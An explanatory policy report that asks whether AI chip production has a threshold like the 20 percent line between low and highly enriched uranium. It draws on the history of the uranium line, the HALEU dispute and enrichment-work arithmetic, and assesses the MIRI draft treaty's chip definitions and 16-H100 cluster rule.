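# Whether AI chip production has a technical threshold like the line between low and highly enriched uranium

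## Uranium enrichment and AI chip production in outline

Nuclear agreements distinguish between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium fuels civilian power reactors, and a state can make and trade it under inspection. Highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb, so the rules for it are much stricter. Because inspectors can measure which class uranium belongs to, a government can accept a ban on making weapons material and still run its power stations.

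An agreement to slow the development of artificial intelligence might do something similar with AI accelerators, chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing accelerators and track the production of new ones. A cap on production would go further. It would be far easier to accept if it exempted the chips in phones, cars and personal computers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that controls on computing power exclude small-scale and non-AI uses. Whether a cap could do so depends on whether accelerators, or the way companies make them, have a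 property that works as enrichment does for uranium.

The question is relevant in late 2026 because the United States and China have started to talk about AI. They agreed on a standing AI dialogue in September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their presidents met in Shenzhen in November and are due to meet again in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A production cap would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests how far. But negotiators who did take up a cap would have to decide early which chips it covers.

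### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. The two are chemically the same element, but only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and also the process of raising that share. Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed so that the heavier uranium-238 collects at the outer wall and the lighter uranium-235 nearer the centre. One centrifuge changes the proportions only slightly, so plants connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

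Most nuclear power plants need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the *Glossary* of Centrus Energy, an American supplier of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes enriched uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). It treats HEU as "direct use" material, which a bomb maker could use without enriching it further. LEU is "indirect use" material, which would need more enrichment first.

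The 20 percent boundary between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) reflects history as well as physics. In theory, a device could work with uranium enriched to only 10 percent, according to *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper on the website of Australia's foreign ministry. It would need a great deal of uranium, though, because the required mass rises as enrichment falls. The term "weapons-grade" usually refers to metal at very high enrichment. In practice, the two classes differ in how long it takes to make bomb components. The IAEA estimates that a state with all its facilities built and tested could do so in 7 to 10 days from HEU metal and 3 to 12 months from LEU.

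### One accelerator, from design to server

The H100, an accelerator that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is no longer the newest, but it has become the customary unit for counting computing capacity. To design the chip, NVIDIA's engineers first describe the circuit in code, and software converts the code into a file that gives the geometry of every layer. Designers of phone, car and PC chips use the same sort of software and produce the same sort of file. NVIDIA owns no fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, so it sends the file to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

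A mask shop then writes each layer onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one printing step. A modern chip needs several dozen masks. Mask shops serve every kind of chip customer, but a finished mask set is specific to one design, so it is the first physical object in the sequence made only for the accelerator.

In the fab, a blank silicon wafer, 300 millimetres across, passes through a long series of machines that coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it, etch away material and deposit new material, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. TSMC makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm node (a named generation of manufacturing process). The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Fabs use the same family of processes to make phone and PC processors and the chips in gaming graphics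 cards. Most car chips use older nodes, although some driver-assistance processors do not. The fab needs a different mask set and some adjustments to switch between these products, but most of the equipment stays in place.

The wafer now holds a grid of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that will do the computing. An H100 die measures about 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of them, or some 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. Units that multiply matrices take up much of the H100 die. Phone and PC processors often contain such units too, on a smaller scale, for tasks like sharpening photographs or recognising speech.

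The chips' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. It consists of stacked memory dies with vertical connections running through the silicon. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate production, and they make the individual dies in plants much like those that supply ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers. Stacking the dies is more specialised, but the customers for stacked memory also include makers of scientific supercomputer processors and some networking chips.

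In advanced packaging, a plant places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and fixes the assembly to a base that connects it to a circuit board. The same kind of plant packages server processors and network switches that consist of several dies. Testing takes place before and after packaging, on equipment that handles many kinds of logic chip. It also identifies dies that can be sold despite a few faulty processing blocks, since the server version of the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 blocks in NVIDIA's full design.

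In the last step of production, manufacturers mount the packaged accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers. NVIDIA lists configurations with four or eight H100s, each drawing up to 700 watts. The firms that assemble these servers also build ordinary web and storage servers.

### What makes an accelerator fast

AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as the model processes large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. According to Sastry and colleagues, training is the part of development that uses the most computation, while deployment can involve many copies of one model running at the same time.

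Three specifications determine how well a chip does either job: how many operations it performs per second, how fast it moves data to and from its memory (memory bandwidth), and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect). NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and an interconnect of 900 gigabytes per second between accelerators.

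A rough calculation shows how memory bandwidth can limit a chip's speed. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one word fragment for one user, the H100 has to read all the parameters from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic requires about 140 billion operations, which take about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. The computing units would therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. Training processes thousands of word fragments at once, so operations per second usually matter more than memory bandwidth. But a large model trains on thousands of accelerators, which have to combine their adjustments after every step, and a slow interconnect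 can delay them all.

US export controls measure the first of these specifications as total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

"MacTOPS" is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. For each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why there is a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

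The H100's data sheet needs some care here. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared matrix and so doubles its rated speed. The Bureau counts only dense matrices, for which the rate is half as high, about 990 trillion. In the formula this is 2 × 495, and

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840.

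Scher and colleagues start from 989 trillion operations per second and get 15,824, which differs only because of rounding. With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs twice as fast on inputs half as long, so the result hardly changes. With the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing, it performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 4,300. The chip's official TPP is the highest of these results.

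TPP leaves out memory bandwidth and interconnect, so two chips with the same score can perform quite differently. Scher and colleagues, whose draft counts computing capacity in H100-equivalents (multiples of one H100's speed), accept this weakness because they think memory and other features matter, but less than the number of operations per second.

### Where a line could go

A cap on AI chip production needs a definition of what to count as well as a number. Negotiators could apply a threshold to the factory, to the finished chip or to the quantity that someone holds, and people arguing about the uranium comparison can easily confuse these.

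A rule for factories might apply to every fab that runs a certain process node, or to every plant with EUV machines or advanced packaging lines. In principle, inspectors would then not have to examine individual chips, but the rule would also cover many chips that aren't made for AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made at the 28 nm node or better, which includes an enormous range of ordinary electronics, and it treats AI accelerators as only a subset. The line between low and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is based on the material's enrichment level, not the equipment used to make it. A cascade that produces reactor fuel can also contribute to producing HEU, so a ban on all centrifuges would take away the civilian fuel along with the weapons material.

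The 20 percent threshold applies to a property of the uranium itself, so an inspector can measure a sample's enrichment without knowing which plant it came from or what its owner intends to do with it. For chips, the nearest equivalent would be a threshold in TPP or memory bandwidth, or a test of whether the maker sells the chip for data centres. US export rules already combine TPP with such a marketing test. The TPP threshold is closer to the uranium model, because the marketing test depends on what the seller does rather than on the chip itself.

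The nuclear system also has thresholds for quantity. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for LEU, which at 4 percent enrichment means nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

Computing capacity has comparable limits, at least on paper. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They also propose to ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Reaching that total would take 16 H100s about two years of running continuously at full speed, so a secret run on permitted hardware would be impractically slow. US export law sets a looser, yearly limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in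 its February 2025 text, allows exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single eligible recipient, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

These limits depend on a way of adding unlike items together, and the methods for uranium and chips differ. For some purposes the IAEA counts in "effective kilograms", which for uranium enriched to 1 percent or more are its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 4 percent and 200 kilograms at 20 percent both contain 40 kilograms of uranium-235, but the first counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and the second as 8. TPP has no similar adjustment for concentration. Under the formula that Scher and colleagues use, 160 chips with a tenth of an H100's speed count the same as 16 H100s.

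## Where the 20 percent uranium line came from and why it works

The 20 percent line grew out of American plans to export research reactors. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium for peaceful use in other countries. American companies hoped to sell research reactors abroad, since a country that bought one might later buy a power reactor. In August 1954 the National Security Council backed the exports but specified fuel "of less than weapons grade". The government had no official definition of weapons grade. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed one in a memorandum that year. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces today's line to that memorandum.

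Hafstad began with the physics. At about 5 percent uranium-235, he wrote, a nuclear explosion would take an infinite mass of uranium. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had advised that 10 percent material was unsuitable for any practical weapon, although it could give no definite limit. Above 10 percent the danger depended on how much uranium a country held. Hafstad offered an approximate formula for the smallest amount that could produce an explosion of one kiloton, or 1,000 tons of TNT:

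kg of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

C is the fraction of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, C is 0.2 and C^1.7 is about 0.065, so the answer is 2 / 0.065, or roughly 31 kilograms.

| Enrichment | C^1.7 | Uranium needed | Uranium-235 in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.020 | 100 kg | 10 kg |
| 20 percent | 0.065 | 31 kg | 6.2 kg |
| 93 percent | 0.884 | 2.3 kg | 2.1 kg |

Nothing changes abruptly at 20 percent, and the formula's result falls smoothly from 34 kilograms at 19 percent to 28 kilograms at 21 percent. The formula is unreliable at low enrichment. At 5 percent it gives about 330 kilograms, but Hafstad himself estimated that no finite amount would be enough. He acknowledged that the formula was of limited use there, and he treated 10 percent material as "safe in any quantity" even though the first row of the table gives 100 kilograms for it.

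Hafstad chose 20 percent mainly to suit the reactors. American research reactors ran on 93 percent fuel, which the government did not intend to export. A reactor using 20 percent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235, so he expected it to cost little more and be almost as useful. He thought that building a weapon from such fuel would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he didn't rule it out. He therefore proposed that foreign countries could have uranium enriched up to 20 percent, but that no country could hold more than the formula's amount of uranium enriched above 10 percent.

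### How the mass limit disappeared

The limit on quantity soon proved too low. Hafstad had assumed that most buyers would want very small reactors and could make do with 10 percent fuel. On that assumption, 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would have supplied between three and fifty reactors. But many customers preferred 20 percent fuel, and several bought American 5-megawatt reactors with 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium in the core. One such reactor used most of a country's allowance, and refuelling it would break the limit, because the spent fuel stayed on the site.

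In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade fuel. Under Hafstad's formula each country could have received about 2 kilograms of it, too little to run any research reactor in the megawatt range. Brown and Glaser count almost 2.7 tons of exports in 1967 alone and nearly 18 tons by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported weapon-grade fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, recounts in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* that both powers used research reactors to build alliances. They sent weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons.

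India's first nuclear test, in 1974, revived interest in the 20 percent limit. In 1978 the United States started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels for research reactors, but it did not bring back the limit on quantity. Two years later an international study under the IAEA described 20 percent as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability", a stronger claim than any Hafstad had made.

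American domestic rules also used the 20 percent line. The Atomic Energy Commission exempted uranium below 20 percent from its strictest security requirements, whatever the quantity, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same threshold in 1979. The details remain classified, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, suggest one reason was that hardly anyone then used uranium in the 10 to 20 percent range except in research reactors, which held small amounts. They also suggest that a little more risk from uranium would have seemed unimportant because the industry representatives who advised the commission expected power reactors to run on plutonium, which is a much better bomb material.

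### The dispute over HALEU

That second expectation proved wrong, and the first is now becoming outdated. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the low-enriched range. Kemp and colleagues start HALEU at 10 percent, while the nuclear industry usually starts it at 5. Very small reactors use neutrons so inefficiently that they cannot run on ordinary fuel, and higher enrichment makes the engineering easier in most designs, so designers have moved close to the legal maximum. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports planned enrichments of 18.5 percent for TerraPower's Natrium reactor and 19.75 percent for Oklo's Aurora. A single reactor may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

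Kemp and colleagues asked whether someone could make a bomb from this fuel without enriching it further. They used unclassified data in a Manhattan Project formula for explosive yield and concluded that uranium above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. By their estimate, several hundred to 1,000 kilograms of 19.75 percent uranium could match or exceed the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb. That is far more than Hafstad's 31 kilograms, but Hafstad was asking about the minimum for a single kiloton. A 1,000-kilogram sphere of the metal would be 46 centimetres across.

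Stray neutrons from uranium-238 might start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Kemp and colleagues reply that this problem is much worse with plutonium from power reactors, and that bomb makers have used such plutonium successfully. They also cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of the Los Alamos division that designed nuclear weapons, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons. They recommend a new enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent for power-reactor fuel or, failing that, protecting the fuel against theft as strictly as weapons material.

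The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional association with more than 10,000 members, rejected the analysis and the remedy in an open letter. The Society pointed out that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. It argued that turning reactor fuel into a bomb would be very complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States redefining weapons-usable material on its own, because the present categories come from decades of international work through the IAEA.

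In a January 2025 letter that Maize quotes, Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that each country is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the United States has often set a standard first and helped to spread it. They added that the IAEA's standards date from a time when HALEU was used only in small quantities.

They seem to be right on that last point. A good safety record with reactors that hold tens of kilograms is weak evidence about reactors that will hold tonnes. The Society has a better case against the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days applies to highly enriched metal. Even if HALEU needs no further enrichment, a state would first have to recover the metal from finished fuel, and some advanced fuels consist of tiny grains sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic. The 12 percent figure is uncertain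 too, since the exact constants in the yield formula come from classified weapons tests. Both positions are compatible with public reports from US national laboratories, which call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible, as Lyman (2025) notes in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*.

Both sides were willing to leave the matter to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American weapons stockpile. Its administrator, Hruby (2025), wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies study. Hruby left office that month with the change of administration, but the IPFM still expected the study to go ahead. It does not appear to have been published by December 2026.

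The fuel programme has gone ahead without it. The NNSA dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium to make HALEU for industry, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026). In July, the Department of Energy promised a third round of HALEU in *Energy Department to Distribute Third Round of HALEU to NASA and Radiant* (2026).

Security rules may change sooner than the definition. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security requirements, mostly to reduce the burden on reactor owners. One provision, however, would strengthen the protection of HALEU against theft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). The organisation employs Lyman and opposes most of the revision, so its praise for this provision deserves some weight. The NRC's notice, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026),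 set a comment deadline of 27 July.

Lyman has suggested a more exact rule. HALEU containing about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 or more would get the highest level of protection, which requires guards to prevent a theft, not just detect it early. At 19.75 percent enrichment, that is about 100 kilograms of uranium. This would bring back something like Hafstad's second condition, because how material below 20 percent is treated would again depend on its quantity.

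### How much of the work comes before 20 percent

Even if HALEU were useless in a bomb, it would still be most of the way to material that works very well in one. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far a plant separates it. The calculation uses a "value function" for uranium with a fraction x of uranium-235:

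V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the material's mass in kilograms. The waste, called tails, always retains some uranium-235.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the plant needs

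(90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) = 218 kg

of natural uranium and produces 217 kilograms of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. With the masses carried to two decimal places, the work is

1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

The same method works for each part of the journey. If the tails stay at 0.3 percent throughout, the parts add up to the same total:

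| Step | Uranium in | Uranium out | Work | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 4.5 percent | 218 kg | 21.4 kg | 133.1 SWU | 69 percent |
| 4.5 to 20 percent | 21.4 kg | 4.6 kg | 41.4 SWU | 21 percent |
| 20 to 90 percent | 4.6 kg | 1 kg | 18.5 SWU | 10 percent |

Enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes a little over two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90 percent. Reaching the legal line of 20 percent takes about nine tenths. The early work consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and there is a lot of it to remove. The first step removes 197 kilograms of material and the last step less than 4, so the centrifuges have very little left to process in the last step.

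These shares affect breakout time, which is how long a party needs to get from permitted activity to a prohibited quantity of the controlled item. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, which takes about 5,400 SWU to make from natural uranium. A plant with exactly that annual capacity would need a year starting from natural uranium, about 16 weeks from a stock of 4.5 percent fuel, and about 5 weeks from a stock at 20 percent. These figures leave out the time for rearranging the plant, but an operator could also save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

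The operator could use the same machines, because a centrifuge separates the two isotopes in the same way whether the gas inside is at 1 percent or 50 percent. To go higher, the operator can change the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages, or feed the product of one run back in for another. The safety rules become stricter, because highly enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in a container that would be safe for reactor fuel. Civilian plants are also large. A big power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that much to 4.5 percent takes about 125,000 SWU. The same capacity could produce around 23 significant quantities of 90 percent uranium.

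Because the 20 percent line applies to the material and not to the plant, inspectors have to keep visiting to check what the plant produces. Governments that don't trust this arrangement tend to ask for a ban on enrichment itself, which is simpler to verify. In *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, Mintz and Sharp (2026) argue that the Trump administration contradicts itself by insisting on zero enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of the same technology.

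### Five properties to look for in a chip line

Five properties help the uranium line work: it has a physical basis, civilian uses fit below it, inspectors can tell from a sample which side of it the uranium is on, it is stable over time, and crossing it takes noticeable work. A proposed line for AI chips can be judged on the same five properties, but it would be unfair to require all of them in full, since the uranium line doesn't fully have them either.

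The 20 percent line has a physical basis, but physics does not single out that number. The firm limit is about 5 or 6 percent, below which uranium at normal density cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction in any amount. Ordinary reactor fuel is below that limit. As enrichment rises from there to 90 percent, bombs become smaller and easier to build. A line makes sense anywhere in a broad part of that range. Hafstad could have defended 15 percent about as well as 20, and Kemp and colleagues now defend 12. The needs of research reactors in the 1950s mostly explain why the line was set at 20.

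Civilian uses fit below the line quite well, partly because governments spent decades adapting them. Power reactors were never much of a problem, but research reactors were, and the conversion programme that started in 1978 had to develop fuels that pack more uranium into the same space. The programme was still unfinished in 2016, when a National Academies committee recommended further work on very dense fuels for the most powerful American research reactors, according to IPFM's *U.S. National Academies report on reducing the use of HEU* (2016). Brown and Glaser give 2035 as the target date for ending civilian use of highly enriched uranium. The fit also depends on where the line is. The Natrium and Aurora reactors meet a 20 percent limit but not a 12 percent one, although Kemp and colleagues believe that many reactor designs could adapt to the lower limit at modest cost.

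Uranium enrichment is well suited to measurement. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, so an inspector with a portable detector can estimate enrichment through the wall of a container. For greater precision, a laboratory can sort the atoms in a small sample by weight. Even dust can be enough for a measurement. In early 2023, IAEA inspectors found particles enriched to nearly 84 percent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared production of up to 60 percent. But measuring a sample gives only that sample's enrichment, so the IAEA also needs records of how much uranium a country has, and it can still miss an undeclared plant.

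The line's stability is harder to judge. Uranium at 4.5 percent is no closer to being a bomb than it was in 1954, and no research programme will change that. The 20 percent figure has also lasted for some seventy years. Policy has been much less steady: the United States dropped the mass limit, then ignored the enrichment limit for two decades, then returned to it. Crossing the line also used to be far more expensive, because the American enrichment plants of the 1950s pushed gas through porous barriers and used about fifty times as much electricity per unit of work as modern centrifuges do. Kemp and colleagues add that the computing tools for designing weapons have spread around the world, which makes control of the material more important than it was.

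The work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium depends heavily on where a country starts. From ordinary reactor fuel, about 30 percent of the total effort remains, which would be difficult to complete unnoticed in a plant under inspection. From 19.75 percent uranium, only about a tenth remains, so a large stock of this HALEU leaves much less time to react. Much of the warning time that people credit to the 20 percent line has come from the habit of staying far below it. A production cap on chips would similarly depend on how long a fab needs to switch from permitted products to capped ones.

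## The view that AI accelerators can be told apart from other chips

Some people who want to control AI hardware think that chips already have a usable dividing line. They argue that an H100 differs so much from a phone processor that a treaty could restrict accelerators and leave ordinary electronics alone. The most detailed version of this view is in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until there is a safe way to do it.

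They accept that fabs use some of the same processes for accelerators and phone chips, but consider the finished chips "easily differentiated". They write that current accelerators have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised units for multiplying matrices. They call this a snapshot and expect designs to change.

HBM is a clearer marker of an AI chip than matrix units are. It often moves data several times as fast as the conventional memory in PCs and graphics cards, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Phones, laptops and current gaming cards don't use HBM, but phone processors do have matrix units, only fewer. Checking for both features identifies AI chips better than checking for one. For example, a rule based on HBM alone would count the processors in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer as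 AI chips, although they have no dedicated matrix units.

Analysts already separate accelerators from other chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. For NVIDIA's share, it counts the flagship data-centre products and leaves out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. But its analysts work from NVIDIA's revenue, prices and announcements, so they rely on how the company labels its products. A cap on accelerators would give NVIDIA a reason to disguise them as other products, which it has little reason to do now.

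Accelerators are also rare. Sastry and colleagues call them a "small and distinct subset" of all chips and estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips (7 nm or better) produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Accelerators' share of factory capacity was larger than their share of chips, because an H100 die takes up about ten times as much of a wafer as a phone processor, and production has grown quickly since. Even so, a rule that covered only accelerators would exempt nearly all the world's chips.

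### How the MIRI draft would control production

The draft describes a broad class of chips made at 28 nm or better and defines "AI chips" as those in the class "designed primarily for AI computations". The definition may also include hardware that was designed for other uses but could be effectively repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues leave the exact wording to an annex they haven't written.

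The rules for a chip would depend on how that annex classified it. Treaty members could trade non-AI chips freely among themselves and would need authorisation only to sell them to non-members. Inspectors would track AI chips from the fabrication of the HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reached a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track production at a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

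The draft would also allow, but not require, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, to cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow for the replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. Scher and colleagues suggest no figure, and both governments would have to agree on one.

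Even people who favour strict controls rarely propose caps of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, one of them the MIRI draft. They write that any agreement has to specify which chip types it tracks. They limit their own analysis to AI accelerators and leave it to others to study whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to break the rules.

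Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring production is feasible, because so few companies make EUV machines, HBM and advanced logic. Scher and colleagues add that only two or three plants probably run the 5 nm processes on which most accelerators depend. This is a strong practical argument, because inspectors would need to watch only a handful of sites, and a secret factory would be very hard to build. But those sites also make phone and PC processors, so inspectors would still need a rule for deciding which chips to count.

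If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would check that each fab had closed or was making only other products. A ban would depend far more on the definition of an AI chip than monitoring does. If manufacturers only have to register AI chips, inspectors can add a doubtful chip to the register with little burden. Under a ban, they would have to forbid the chip or leave it unrestricted. A cap falls in between, because each doubtful chip that inspectors count uses up part of the quota.

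Scher and colleagues also admit that it is difficult to tell what a chip does from the outside. This fits with their claim that the chips are easy to distinguish, if the person doing it has the design files or can open the package. An inspector at the factory gate who sees only sealed packages would have much less information.

### The 16-H100 rule

Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". The two claims are compatible, because two groups can be easy to tell apart at the extremes and still have no clear boundary. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, has no HBM, but it contains matrix units, has about a third of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) and can train small AI models.

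The draft bases its main duties on how much computing capacity someone has in one place, so it requires monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same location, if the links between separate machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so a third in the same building would put the group over it. About 48 RTX 4090s would also reach the limit, if the clause on repurposed hardware applies to them.

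Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody combined them or moved them around to avoid inspection. The cutoff is 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

They also picked it to fit their limits on training. Besides the ban on runs above 10^24 operations, the draft requires approval for any run above 10^22. To see how long 16 H100s would take to reach these totals, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and suppose that the chips achieve half of it:

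16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, an unmonitored group could reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, in about 7.3 days, and 10^24 in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the authors consider close to the state of the art in August 2025, required about 3 × 10^24 operations. That would take the same 16 chips six years.

The rule gives much less protection against changes to existing models. The draft treats any further training of a model from before the treaty as "post-training" and prohibits it above 10^23 operations. By the same calculation, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. Developers have already published the parameters of many powerful models, so someone with legal, unmonitored hardware could break this part of the treaty in that time.

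The 16-H100 limit resembles Hafstad's 1954 limit on how much uranium a country could hold above 10 percent enrichment. Hafstad and Scher and colleagues each estimated how much a dangerous project would need and set the limit lower. But Hafstad's limit applied to a whole country, while a country could contain any number of separate 16-H100 clusters. A country over Hafstad's limit would also have broken the rules, whereas the owner of a larger cluster would only have to accept monitoring. This should make the chip limit easier to keep in place as ordinary demand grows. Hafstad's limit failed because customers wanted bigger reactors than expected, and one rack of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system, with 72 accelerators, already far exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

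Eight H100s can do everything that 16 can in twice the time, whereas too little uranium for a bomb will not explode however long its owner waits. The chip limit therefore works by slowing prohibited training runs, and it becomes weaker as developers learn to train models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. They would try to keep the limit from weakening by restricting research into better training methods. They also consider lowering it to 8, although they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find even now.

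The cluster rule cannot determine which chips a production cap should count, because it applies to the people who hold chips, and a factory sells them one at a time. The Executive Council could set an annual limit in H100-equivalents to account for differences in speed between accelerators. But it would still have to decide whether to count gaming cards, or the matrix units in a billion phones.

### What other proposals would control

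The most literal version of the uranium comparison is a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* (2023). SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") chips apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The author calls them "the enriched uranium of AI" and wants governments to consider banning faster ones. The author argues that the basic physics of a bomb is widely known and the hard part has always been making the material, just as language models are simple to design but making the chips for them takes an enormous international supply chain.

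This description of the controlled item is too broad. The author contrasts SIMD chips with the general-purpose processors in most computers, but those processors have had SIMD instructions for decades. A ban would therefore depend entirely on a speed threshold, which the post doesn't specify. It would probably also cover gaming cards, as the author recognises. There is some technical reason to include them, since consumer graphics chips could potentially replace data-centre ones, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from the AI policy think tank IAPS. It suggests that Chinese buyers' interest in consumer chips will depend largely on whether they can get good accelerators from Chinese manufacturers.

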